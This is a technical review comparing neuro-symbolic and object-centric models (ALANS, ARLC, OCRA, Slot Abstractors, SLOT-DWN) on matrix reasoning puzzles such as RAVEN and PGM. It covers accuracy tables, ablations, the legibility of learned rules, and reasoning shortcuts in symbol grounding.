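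*Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) presents a different algebraic solver, which is not trained on the puzzles. The paper argues that a task cannot be novel to a machine that has been optimised on data from it. The solver takes attribute values from standard object detectors and uses "invariance modules" to extract patterns from the first two rows. It therefore needs no rule labels, but more of the knowledge has to come from the modules.

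### Three tests with rules left out

Zhang and colleagues designed the systematicity, productivity and localism tests for ALANS. For each test, they generated 10,000 puzzles on 3x3 grids and used 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They did this twice, once with RAVEN's method of making wrong answer choices and once with I-RAVEN's. They changed only the distribution of the rules between training and testing, so the panels look the same in both.

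The systematicity test requires new matrices in forms that ALANS has already used in training. The productivity test moves from constant and progression rules to arithmetic, which requires the two-input form. That form is built into ALANS, but no training puzzle has needed it. The localism test moves from arithmetic to constant and progression rules.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Unrelated codes" is a version of ALANS in which each value has its own matrix, with no successor linking them. "Perfect perception" is a version that receives the true attributes instead of the frontend's estimates.

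| Test | CoPINet | SCL | ALANS | ALANS, unrelated codes | ALANS, perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAVEN's candidates** | | | | | |
| Systematicity | 59.3 | 37.4 | 78.5 | 52.7 | 93.9 |
| Productivity | 60.0 | 51.1 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 90.2 |
| Localism | 60.1 | 47.8 | 80.5 | 59.8 | 95.3 |
| Average | 59.8 | 45.4 | 79.6 | 48.7 | 93.1 |
| **I-RAVEN's candidates** | | | | | |
| Systematicity | 18.4 | 24.9 | 64.8 | 52.8 | 84.9 |
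| Productivity | 29.1 | 22.2 | 65.6 | 32.1 | 86.6 |
| Localism | 31.9 | 30.0 | 65.9 | 50.7 | 91.0 |
| Average | 26.4 | 25.7 | 65.4 | 45.2 | 87.5 |

ALANS beat all eight single networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, by 20 points with RAVEN's candidates and 39 with I-RAVEN's. CoPINet, the best of the eight, lost more than half of its accuracy when the candidates no longer revealed the answer, so the answer-set shortcut evidently still works when the rules change. ALANS also lost accuracy, by 14 points, although it predicts the missing panel without using the candidates. Poorer perception explains only part of this drop, because the version with perfect perception also lost about 6 points.

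CoPINet solves only 31.9 percent of ordinary 3x3 grid puzzles on I-RAVEN, so its fall to 26.4 percent when the rules are new is small, although Zhang and colleagues describe the single networks' results as a devastating drop. SCL is a better test of whether new rules cause the failure. Hersche and colleagues retrained it on about 6,000 puzzles per layout, as many as in the new-rule tests. With familiar rules, it solved 63.5 percent of 3x3 grids on RAVEN and 43.0 percent on I-RAVEN, compared with averages of 45.4 and 25.7 percent with new rules. New rules therefore seem to lower SCL's accuracy by about 18 points.

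ALANS's backend seems to lose no accuracy on new rules. With perfect perception and familiar rules, it solves 87.0 percent of ordinary 3x3 grids on RAVEN and 83.2 percent on I-RAVEN, slightly less than it averaged on new rules. One would expect this of a model that solves for the rule in every puzzle. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because some of the test sets with new rules contain only one form of rule, which may make them easier.

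### How much comes from the split and how much from the algebra

ALANS with unrelated codes lacks only the successor. It still has a separate frontend and backend, the three forms of rule, the regression and the rule labels. With RAVEN's candidates, its average accuracy fell from 79.6 to 48.7 percent, 11 points below CoPINet, a single network that trains without rule labels. Separating perception from reasoning is therefore not enough by itself.

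The toy example shows why the codes matter. If the matrices for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are unrelated, the row 1, 2, 3 requires one *T* and the row 1, 3, 4 requires another, so no single matrix corresponds to the sum rule that both rows follow. Training can push the codes towards a pattern that suits the rules in the training data, but that pattern helps less with rules of another form. This probably explains why this version did worst on productivity, where the training data contained no arithmetic.

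I-RAVEN's candidate answers allow a fairer comparison because CoPINet cannot use the shortcut there. The split design with unrelated codes is 19 points more accurate than CoPINet. The successor adds another 20 points, and perfect perception adds another 22. On this dataset, the algebra contributes about as much as all the other differences between the split design and CoPINet combined.

The first 19 points do not isolate the effect of separation either, because they also include the effects of the named attributes, the three forms and the rule labels, none of which CoPINet has. But the version with unrelated codes may understate what a split can do, because its backend is designed for values that combine by multiplication, and unrelated codes do not. A backend designed for unrelated codes, like the part of NVSA that handles distribute three, might make better use of the same scene descriptions.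 Zhang and colleagues did not test the remaining combination, a single network with successor codes inside it, so the experiment cannot show whether the algebra depends on the split.

### Ordinary puzzles

ALANS's advantage disappears when the test puzzles follow the same rules as the training puzzles. Zhang and colleagues report the following scores, in percent, across all seven layouts.

| Model | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
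|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| SCL, as run by Zhang and colleagues | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| ALANS | 74.4 | 78.5 |
| ALANS, perfect perception | 94.4 | 93.5 |

ALANS does no better than SCL here, and this version of SCL scores well below its published results. The designers' knowledge of how values and rules are structured did not make up for the frontend's errors.

Different layouts are hard for ALANS and for people. On RAVEN, ALANS did worst on the layout people find easiest, a single central shape, where it solved 69.1 percent of puzzles, compared with 98.4 percent when given perfect perception. It did best on 2x2 grids, solving 80.2 percent. A likely reason is that candidate answers with a single central shape can differ only in type, size and colour, and the frontend reads colour least reliably. In a grid, candidates can also differ in the number or position of shapes, which the frontend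 reads well.

Even with perfect perception, inducing rules is less accurate than choosing them from a complete list. ALANS, which induces rules, solves 87.0 percent of RAVEN's 3x3 grids when it receives the true attributes, while NVSA's backend, which chooses from a list, solves 96.9 percent. If the rules are known in advance, induction has no benefit to offset this gap of about ten points.

### Reading an induced rule

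For the puzzle worked by hand, PrAE can print the word "arithmetic" and a probability. The program for that rule defines what "arithmetic" means. ALANS can print the rule's form, "binary", and a matrix.

In the toy code, one could learn to read such matrices, since *S*⁰ always means a sum and *S*¹ a sum plus one, but in a trained model the entries have no fixed meaning. If training had produced −*Z* instead of *Z*, every value's code would change sign and the matrix for the sum would be −*S*⁰, yet the distances between codes and the model's predictions would stay the same. Other changes of this kind alter every entry, so two training runs could represent the same rule by matrices that look nothing alike.

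One can still discover what a matrix does by testing it on different inputs. If it turns 1 and 2 into 3, 2 and 2 into 4, and 1 and 4 into 5, it is a sum. This is much easier than finding a rule inside a single network, because the matrix's inputs and outputs are named attribute values. The matrix also passes the intervention test described earlier. Replacing *S*⁰ with *S*¹ in the toy code changes the prediction from three shapes to four, as it should. But a person has to run experiments to interpret the rule, whereas PrAE prints it.

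Later systems learn rules in a more legible form. Learn-VRF, which Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, built for the purpose, uses vectors in which binding works like addition. Written with ordinary numbers, each of its rules has the form

missing value = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) − (*c*₄ + *c*₅ + *c*₆).

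Each term is a weighted mixture of the visible panels and zero. Training sets the weights using the true attribute values and the correct answers, without rule labels. Keeping only the largest weight in each term turns the rule into a formula. In the next table, subscripts give the row and then the column, so *p*₃₁ is the value in the third row and first column.

| Rule in RAVEN | Learned formula, simplified |
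|---|---|
| Arithmetic, sum | *p*₃₁ + *p*₃₂ |
| Arithmetic, difference | *p*₃₁ − *p*₃₂ |
| Progression | *p*₃₁ + *p*₁₃ − *p*₁₁ |
| Distribute three, shifted right, and constant | *p*₃₁ + *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₂ |
| Distribute three, shifted left, and constant | *p*₃₂ + *p*₁₂ − *p*₁₁ |

The first two formulas are what a person would write. The progression formula takes the first value of the last row and adds the total change across the first row, which works because the step is the same in every row. The formulas for distribute three are stranger. In these puzzles, the three values move one place to the right or left from each row to the next. After two moves to the right, *p*₃₁ equals *p*₁₂, so the two cancel and leave *p*₁₁, the correct answer. The formula does not use the fact that each row contains the same three values, and it would fail on a puzzle that arranged them in some other way. This is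 easier to see in a formula than it would be in a matrix.

Learn-VRF's formulas refer to particular panels, so the model needs a separate set for each row. It uses the first two sets to decide which rule applies and the third to predict the answer. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*, point out that nothing forces the three sets to express the same rules, so the formula selected may differ from the one that produces the answer. Their model, ARLC, refers to panels by their position relative to the row it is predicting, so all three rows can share one set of rules.

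ARLC has only 480 trainable weights, and its learned rules work as well as hand-written ones. Given the true attribute values, it solved 92.4 percent of I-RAVEN with rules learned from scratch, 92.4 percent with rules programmed by Camposampiero and colleagues, and 92.6 percent when they trained the programmed rules further. Most of the errors come from progression and arithmetic on position, which require looking at each place separately, while ARLC's formulas handle each panel as a whole. These limits on what the formulas can express are also part of the reason they are easier to read than a matrix.

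Legible rules can also be wrong, but they are easy to check. Camposampiero and colleagues give an example with the colours 9, 0, 9 in the first row, 6, 3, 9 in the second and 3, 2 in the third. The sum rule fits both complete rows and predicts 5. A simple formula for distribute three, which only requires every row to have the same total, also fits them but predicts 13, so ARLC would have to choose between the two at random. The researchers therefore let the formula also check that the first row and first column have the same total. They say this resolves the example, but the first column is 9, 6, 3, which also adds up to 18, so the formula still fits.

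## Keeping the split but learning the reasoner

ALANS and ARLC learn their rules, but people still supply the attributes that the rules act on. Other models keep perception and reasoning separate without people specifying attributes or rules. Their frontend learns to divide an image into objects by itself, and their backend learns from correct answers alone. The designers instead build their knowledge into the architecture, mainly by limiting what the backend receives.

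### Finding objects without labels

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the frontend that these models use. It represents an image by a small set of vectors called slots, each of which should end up describing one object. Slot attention works in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each position.
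2. The model fills the slots with random numbers from a single distribution, so no slot starts with a special role.
3. It divides each position among the slots according to how well they match it.
4. Each slot receives a weighted average of its positions, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.

Steps 3 and 4 run three times. The share of position *i* that goes to slot *j* is

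*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(*M*ᵢₗ),

where *M* is the match score and the sum runs over all slots *l*. The shares of a position add up to one, so the slots compete for it. If part of a square matches slot A with a score of 2 and slot B with a score of 0, A gets 88 percent of it and B gets 12 percent. The update then makes A more like the square, and A wins more of the square in the next round.

Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into an image and a mask showing which region the slot covers, and the model learns by making the combined images match the original. On scenes with up to six 3D shapes, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. An ordinary network in place of slot attention scored 60.4. For flat shapes, the score was 91.3 when they were coloured but 69.4 when they were white on black and colour could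 not help separate them. Slots also do not always hold objects, and in one of five training runs on images of Tetris-like blocks, the model divided the image into stripes.

### Letting only comparisons through

A backend that receives the slots themselves can still memorise the objects in its training data. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, describe a family of models that prevent this. They define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to reasoning. For objects *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the backend receives

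*R* = { *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) }, for every pair with *i* ≠ *j*.

In the rows "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane", the first and third objects match and the second differs, so the backend receives the same input for both. Whatever it learns from the first row therefore applies to the second.

The models usually compare two objects by a dot product, which multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results to give a single number. WReN also processes panels in pairs, but its pair network can pass on any detail of the two panels rather than only one number.

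This restriction suits rules about sameness better than arithmetic. The row 1, 3, 4 follows the sum rule and the row 2, 4, 5 does not, yet the differences between their panels are identical. A backend that received only these differences could not distinguish the rows. Webb and colleagues note that dot products can approximate any comparison if the two objects in a pair have separate learned encoders. Such a comparison could simply return the first object's value. The backend could then compute sums, but it would also receive the details that the bottleneck is meant to remove.

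### OCRA and Slot Abstractors

The first models with a relational bottleneck, ESBN and CoRelNet, needed a separate image of each object. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, combined the bottleneck with slot attention in a model called OCRA. For each slot, OCRA computes one vector *z* for the object's appearance and another, *m*, for its position. It describes the pair *i*, *j* by

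*r*ᵢⱼ = (*z*ᵢ*W* · *z*ⱼ*W*) *w* + *m*ᵢ*V* + *m*ⱼ*V*.

The learned matrix *W* picks out the features that matter for the task, and the dot product reduces the comparison to one number. OCRA multiplies this number by the vector *w* to get a vector to which it can add the two positions. A transformer then looks for patterns among the pairs.

The positions are necessary because slots come out in random order. When Webb and colleagues gave slots to ESBN and CoRelNet, which do not track positions in this way, both scored close to chance on three of four tasks. The positions could also undermine the bottleneck. A nonlinear transformation of *m* might recover an object's shape from the area its slot covers, so the researchers allowed only a linear one.

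OCRA becomes too expensive when there are many objects. A PGM puzzle needs 144 slots, 16 for each of nine panels, which makes about 20,000 pairs, and the transformer has to relate each pair to all the others. This did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, solved the problem by using the comparisons as weights:

new *s* = softmax( (*zQ*)(*zK*)ᵀ / √*D* ) *sU*.

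Here *s* starts as the positions of the objects, *Q*, *K* and *U* are learned matrices, and *D* is the length of the vectors. The objects' appearance determines how strongly their entries in *s* mix, but is never part of *s*. The model runs eight such comparisons in parallel, so it can follow several rules at once.

### A backend made of look-up tables

SLOT-DWN, the newest of these models, has no transformer. Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, built its backend from small tables of zeros and ones. It works as follows:

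1. The model discards slots that cover no meaningful region and sorts the others from top to bottom and left to right.
2. It turns each of a slot's 64 numbers into five bits by comparing the number with five thresholds. With thresholds of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, 0.3 becomes 11100 and 0.7 becomes 11110. Similar values thus differ in few bits.
3. For every pair of objects, 320 comparison tables each read one bit from the first object and the corresponding bit from the second. The same 320 tables serve all pairs.
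4. Another layer of tables reads four bits at a time from the results. Training determines which bits each table reads and what it outputs.
5. The number of ones in the final output is the candidate's score.

A comparison table has four entries, one for each combination of two bits. Here are two of the sixteen tables that training could produce.

| First object's bit | Second object's bit | "Same" | "Copy the first" |
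|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to Say Eren and colleagues, the comparison layer encodes how two objects differ rather than what they are. This is true of tables that compute "same" or its opposite, but a table that computes "copy the first" passes on part of an object's description unchanged. The wiring gives each table corresponding inputs from the two objects, but it does not ensure that the output is purely a comparison. The researchers do not report which tables training produced.

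### Five objects out of a hundred

The main test of these models uses 100 typographic characters. In its hardest version, the training puzzles contain only five of them and the test puzzles contain the other 95. There are four tasks:

- **Same/different:** decide whether two objects match.
- **Relational match:** given a pair that is either the same or different, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation.
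- **Distribution of three:** complete the second row so that it contains the same three objects as the first.
- **Identity rules:** complete the second row so that it follows the first row's pattern, such as ABA or ABB.

The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing scores 50 percent on the first two tasks and 25 percent on the others. GAMR, by Vaishnav and Serre, examines one part of the image at a time, stores what it finds in a memory and uses it to decide where to look next. The thesis *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) reports that four such steps were enough for all 23 tasks in another visual reasoning test.

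| Model | Slots | Same/different | Relational match | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| GAMR | No | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| GAMR | Yes | 63.0 | 59.6 | 32.8 | 61.9 |
| Transformer | Yes | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | Yes | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Slot Abstractor | Yes | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
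| SLOT-DWN | Yes | 98.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 |

Eren and colleagues compare SLOT-DWN with OCRA here and leave out the Slot Abstractor, which beats SLOT-DWN on three of the four tasks. SLOT-DWN's advantage over OCRA grows with even less training data. After training on only two objects, SLOT-DWN scored 85.3 percent on same/different, compared with OCRA's 66.5 percent.

An object frontend does not produce systematic generalisation by itself. Adding slots made GAMR worse on every task, but this partly reflects how badly GAMR and slots work together. GAMR with slots scored only 61.4 percent on same/different even when training included all 100 objects. The transformer is cleaner evidence because it could clearly use the slots. It scored 98.5 percent on same/different and 99.7 percent on relational match when training included all 100 objects, but 68.5 and 74.0 percent when training included only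 five.

Webb, Mondal and Cohen also tested OCRA and the Slot Abstractor with one part removed at a time. Without slots, the models treated patches of the image as objects. Without the bottleneck, the backend had access to the objects' features.

| Version | OCRA, relational match | OCRA, identity rules | Slot Abstractor, relational match | Slot Abstractor, identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.3 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 96.4 |
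| Without slots | 56.6 | 84.4 | 49.9 | 86.1 |
| Without the bottleneck | 63.6 | 76.6 | 58.2 | 60.0 |

Both parts matter, but the slots matter more for relational match and the bottleneck more for identity rules. Separating the modules achieves little unless they also have the right structure, as with ALANS, which fell behind CoPINet on RAVEN-style candidates when its successor codes were removed.

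The five-object limit applies only to the backend's training. Webb and colleagues first trained OCRA's frontend on 180,000 images of other characters, after removing any that resembled the 100 in the test. Without this pretraining, OCRA scored 58.7 percent on relational match and 53.5 percent on identity rules. SLOT-DWN and the Slot Abstractor use the same pretrained frontend.

The test is also narrower than RAVEN. It applies familiar rules to new objects, and all four tasks can be solved by judging whether objects are the same.

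### Other shapes, other results

In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) tested whether models could judge sameness under greater changes in appearance. They trained the models on irregular outlines and tested them on 13 other sets of shapes, including filled shapes, arrows and straight lines. In match-to-sample, the model chooses which of two shapes matches a third. In the second-order task, it decides whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 sets, and guessing would score 50 percent on every task.

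| Task | OCRA | GAMR | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-to-sample | 83.4 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Same/different | 73.9 | 79.8 | 68.9 |
| Second-order same/different | 65.4 | 72.3 | 66.3 |
| Relational match | 62.5 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

OCRA did no better than ResNet-50 on the two tasks that compare relations, and GAMR, which has no relational bottleneck, beat OCRA on three of the four tasks. Puebla and Bowers say this directly contradicts the claim that OCRA represents abstract relations. Image maps showed that OCRA still based its decisions mainly on the objects, so finding them was probably not the main difficulty. However, the models had unequal prior training. ResNet-50 had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while OCRA's frontend had been trained only on shapes from a synthetic reasoning test. Its slots may have represented filled shapes and arrows poorly, which would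 make even a sound method of comparing them unreliable.

ESBN shows how a bottleneck can appear to work for the wrong reason. When Puebla and Bowers centred each object in its own image, ESBN learned same/different and generalised perfectly to all 13 sets. When they moved the objects around, it could not learn the task at all. Inverting a single pixel made the model trained on centred objects answer "different". It had learned to check whether two images were identical, which a dot product easily detects.

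### Matrix puzzles

Slot Abstractors are the only models in this group with results for all eight PGM regimes. The next table compares their test accuracy with that of the best other network in each regime, as reported by Mondal and colleagues. None of these networks used rule labels in training.

| PGM regime | Best other network | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 98.2 | 91.5 |
| Interpolation | 78.5 | 91.6 |
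| Held-out attribute pairs | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 67.8 | 78.3 |
| Held-out triples | 32.1 | 20.4 |
| Held-out line type | 30.1 | 16.7 |
| Held-out shape colour | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| Extrapolation | 29.0 | 39.3 |

The Slot Abstractor lost no accuracy on colours and sizes between those used in training, and it set a new best score for extrapolation. This may be partly due to the frontend, which Mondal and colleagues trained on images from the neutral regime. Those images cover the full range of colours and sizes, so the withheld values were new only to the backend.

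The model did no better than older networks when a familiar relation governed an attribute it had never governed before. The bottleneck hides what the objects look like, but it has no mechanism for applying a relation learned for size to colour. NVSA, which applies one list of rules to every named attribute, handled such gaps in its I-RAVEN training much better. The datasets differ, but naming attributes plausibly provides a benefit here that slots do not.

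Eren and colleagues tested SLOT-DWN on simpler 3x3 matrices rather than on RAVEN or PGM. Each panel contains one shape, and the rules govern its type, size, shade or rotation along rows, columns or diagonals. They trained the models on plain geometric shapes and tested them on those and on unseen shapes such as stars and card suits.

| Model | One rule: familiar | One rule: unseen | Two rules: familiar | Two rules: unseen | Three rules: familiar | Three rules: unseen |
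|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIQ | 73.3 | 70.2 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 76.0 | 73.2 |
| GAMR | 83.7 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| OCRA | 98.3 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 76.9 |
| Slot Abstractor | 99.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 88.3 | 78.3 |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 70.4 |

SLOT-DWN lost about as much on unseen shapes as OCRA and the Slot Abstractor, but it started from a lower score. Say Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only corresponding bits makes it hard to combine rules on different attributes. DeepIQ, an older model with a separate subnetwork for each attribute, lost only two or three points on unseen shapes, and with three rules it overtook SLOT-DWN. Its accuracy was lower to begin with, but its small drop again suggests that treating attributes separately helps.

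SLOT-DWN's backend needs about 400 times less computation than the Slot Abstractor's on these puzzles. But the frontend, which both models need, accounts for nearly all the computation, so the whole model needs only about 2 percent less.

### What a person can read

A person can display a map of the region each slot covers and see whether the frontend has merged two shapes or cut one in half. Locatello and colleagues recommend this as a check but caution that more work is needed to establish how far these maps explain a model's predictions. The maps do not show what a slot records about its object, because none of the slot's 64 numbers is labelled.

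Some of those numbers may still correspond to attributes. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a relational bottleneck can lead a network to represent separate feature dimensions on its own. Researchers would then have to identify which attribute each dimension represents.

Every step in SLOT-DWN is exact logic, but the model contains no explicit rule such as "progression in size". It looks more legible than a transformer because anyone can read a table with four entries. However, a typical entry would mean something like "output 1 if number 12 is above its third threshold in both objects", and nobody has said what number 12 measures. For distribution of three, the next layer has at least 1,024 tables, each combining four such outputs, and the final score is just a count of ones.

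Say Eren and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a puzzle's rule from the model's internal bits, rather than trying to read rules from the tables. Each puzzle had a single rule, and the probes predicted either its direction or the attribute it governs. Each prediction has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

| Source of the bits | Direction: familiar shapes | Direction: unseen shapes | Attribute: familiar shapes | Attribute: unseen shapes |
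|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary slots | 67.5 | 64.7 | 79.3 | 70.6 |
| Comparison tables | 80.7 | 72.4 | 79.9 | 69.8 |
| Comparison tables with random entries | 75.9 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Next layer | 86.4 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 77.2 |

The comparison tables make the direction of the rule easier to detect, but tables with random entries give most of the same gain. The designers' wiring therefore accounts for more of the gain than anything the tables learned. The attribute the rule applies to is already mostly detectable from the slots, though unevenly. On unseen shapes, the probe recognised rules on size and shade at least 98 percent of the time, but it recognised rules on shape 45 percent of the time and rules on rotation 40 percent.

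Probes show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. As a further check on whether SLOT-DWN reasons, Say Eren and colleagues trained it on distribution of three with randomly chosen "correct" answers, and its accuracy fell to 23.8 percent. This is weak evidence, because random labels would lower accuracy just as much for a model that relied on a shortcut as for one that had learned the rule. Intervening on single table entries would be more informative, and SLOT-DWN's design makes this easy to set up, but they do not report such an experiment.

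## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

PrAE and ALANS have outputs named "size" and "colour", unlike the 64 numbers in a slot, which have no assigned meanings. Anyone who reads "size 3" will take it as a fact about the shape. Researchers can check such readings on RAVEN, because the program that generates its puzzles records the true attributes of every shape and the rule for every attribute.

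### Measuring perception and reasoning separately

The next table gives the results of this check in percent. Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE on 2x2 grids and averaged its scores over all seven layouts. For ALANS, they averaged over the three tests with new rules on 3x3 grids, and the backend only had to identify the form of each rule (unary, binary or ternary). Numbers before a slash are for puzzles with RAVEN's candidate answers, and numbers after it are for puzzles with I-RAVEN's.

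| Attribute | PrAE: values read correctly | PrAE: rules found | ALANS: values read correctly | ALANS: forms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 86.3 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 92.2 | 98.5 / 95.5 | 71.8 / 69.4 |
| Size | 64.7 / 66.6 | 90.1 / 88.3 | 97.1 / 95.9 | 69.8 / 63.9 |
| Colour | 75.3 / 79.5 | 87.4 / 87.3 | 76.3 / 64.7 | 42.9 / 28.4 |

PrAE misread about a third of all sizes but found the right rule for size about nine times out of ten. ALANS, by contrast, read nearly all types and sizes correctly but chose the wrong form of rule about a third of the time, probably because its regression also averages over the less likely readings.

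ALANS did worst on colour, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to colour's larger number of possible values. With I-RAVEN's candidates, it rated the wrong form of colour rule as the most probable in 71.6 percent of puzzles, more often than if it had picked one of the three forms at random. Yet it answered 65.4 percent of the puzzles correctly, so in at least 37 percent it must have had the wrong form of colour rule but still given the right answer. This can happen when two forms predict the same colour, or when the other attributes are enough to pick out the answer.

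Scores for each layout help to locate faults more precisely. The next table shows three of PrAE's layouts on RAVEN.

| Layout | Shapes detected | Sizes read | Size rules found | Colours read | Colour rules found | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single central shape | 96.1 | 68.5 | 99.0 | 75.2 | 97.6 | 76.5 |
| 3x3 grid | 99.7 | 71.4 | 65.3 | 62.7 | 37.5 | 28.6 |
| Shape inside a shape | 71.7 | 53.5 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 92.9 | 48.1 |

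PrAE's errors on 3x3 grids begin when it infers the rules, but it usually infers them correctly when one shape is inside another. That layout has six rules. If errors on them were independent, PrAE would get all six right in about 75 percent of puzzles, but it solves only 48.1 percent. Many of the failures must therefore come later, when the backend applies a correct rule to misread panels or compares its prediction with misread candidates. The frontend's detection of overlapping shapes is the obvious part to improve.

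The images themselves cause some misreadings. PrAE's lowest score for size, 44.4 percent, came on grids inside a larger shape, where Hersche and colleagues found indistinguishable squares.

### Right rules from wrong readings

In puzzles with a single central shape, PrAE found nearly all the size rules even though it often misread the sizes. If its errors were independent, it would read all eight visible sizes correctly in only about 5 percent of puzzles. The backend can tolerate some errors because it works with probabilities, but the large gap between 5 percent and nearly all suggests that many errors are consistent, like the swap of "large" and "small" described earlier.

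The accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues do not show whether the errors are consistent or random. A table of true sizes against reported sizes would show this.

A consistent misreading that leaves the output correct is called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey the theory and the proposed remedies. Let *c* be the true attribute values, and let *b* be the backend's calculation, which turns values into an output. A relabelling *a* replaces some of the values with others. It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one value and

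*b*(*a*(*c*)) = *b*(*c*)

for every *c* in the training data. In a Raven-style puzzle, *c* covers all sixteen panels, because the frontend reads the candidates too, and the output is the chosen candidate. Unlike the answer-set shortcut, a reasoning shortcut uses the matrix and applies real rules to it, but the symbols have the wrong meanings.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always makes the right decision, because either one is a reason to stop. But its explanation is wrong when it reports a red light on a street that has none. If someone reused the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there are people in the road.

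### A colour scale read backwards

The same thing could happen in a matrix puzzle. Suppose a frontend reports every colour *v* on RAVEN's scale of 0 to 9 as 9 − *v*, so 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Slashes separate the rows of the matrix.

| Rule | True colours | Colours as read | Predicted reading | True colour of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2, 2 / 7, 7, 7 / 4, 4, ? | 7, 7, 7 / 2, 2, 2 / 5, 5, ? | 5 | 4 (correct) |
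| Progression | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5, 6 / 6, 7, ? | 8, 7, 6 / 5, 4, 3 / 3, 2, ? | 1 | 8 (correct) |
| Distribute three | 0, 4, 7 / 4, 7, 0 / 7, 0, ? | 9, 5, 2 / 5, 2, 9 / 2, 9, ? | 5 | 4 (correct) |
| Arithmetic, sum | 1, 3, 4 / 2, 5, 7 / 3, 3, ? | 8, 6, 5 / 7, 4, 2 / 6, 6, ? | None: no listed rule fits | – |

The first three rules still lead to the right answer, but the sum fails because 8 + 6 is not 5. A model trained without arithmetic puzzles could therefore solve every training puzzle even if it had all its colours reversed.

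Rule labels would help only if they gave the direction of a progression. The reversal turns "add one" into "subtract one", so the backend's result would contradict a label that gives the direction, but not one that only says "progression". For constant and distribute three, even a complete label would fit the reversed readings.

Shape type is more vulnerable to this problem than colour, because RAVEN never applies arithmetic to type. A frontend could swap triangles with circles and squares with hexagons, leave pentagons alone, and still satisfy every type rule in the dataset. PrAE nevertheless read 99.95 percent of types correctly on RAVEN's 2x2 grids. Rule labels that record the direction of each progression could explain this, since the swap would reverse that direction.

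An error that merges two colours is easier to detect than one that reverses the order of all the colours. In RAVEN, some wrong candidates differ from the answer only in colour, so if the frontend reported those two colours as the same value, the model could not tell the candidates apart.

### What fixes the meaning of a symbol

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts that a task allows:

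number of shortcuts = Σ [ *b*(*a*(*c*)) = *b*(*c*) for every *c* in the training data ] − 1.

The sum runs over all relabellings the frontend could learn. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct labelling. The formula covers only shortcuts that always replace a given combination of values with the same other combination. Its value depends on the rules, the training data, the training loss and the kind of network.

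In the colour example, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules. Ten colours can be renamed in 3,628,800 ways without merging any, including the correct naming. Constant and distribute three depend only on which colours match, so every renaming fits puzzles that use only these two rules, which leaves 3,628,799 shortcuts. If progressions are added and every run of three neighbouring colours must still look like a progression, the renamed colours have to be evenly spaced. Only the correct order and its reverse meet this condition, so one shortcut remains. Adding sums rules out the reverse and leaves no shortcuts.

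Marconato and colleagues show the role of the data with a network that reads handwritten digits but learns only from their sums. If the training data contain just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading of all four digits, because the first new sum fixes the meaning of 5 and the others then fix 4, 3 and 2. More examples of the original two sums would not have helped.

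The training loss can penalise labellings even when they give the right output. For example, it can require the network to redraw the image from its readings, which is difficult if two different digits have the same reading.

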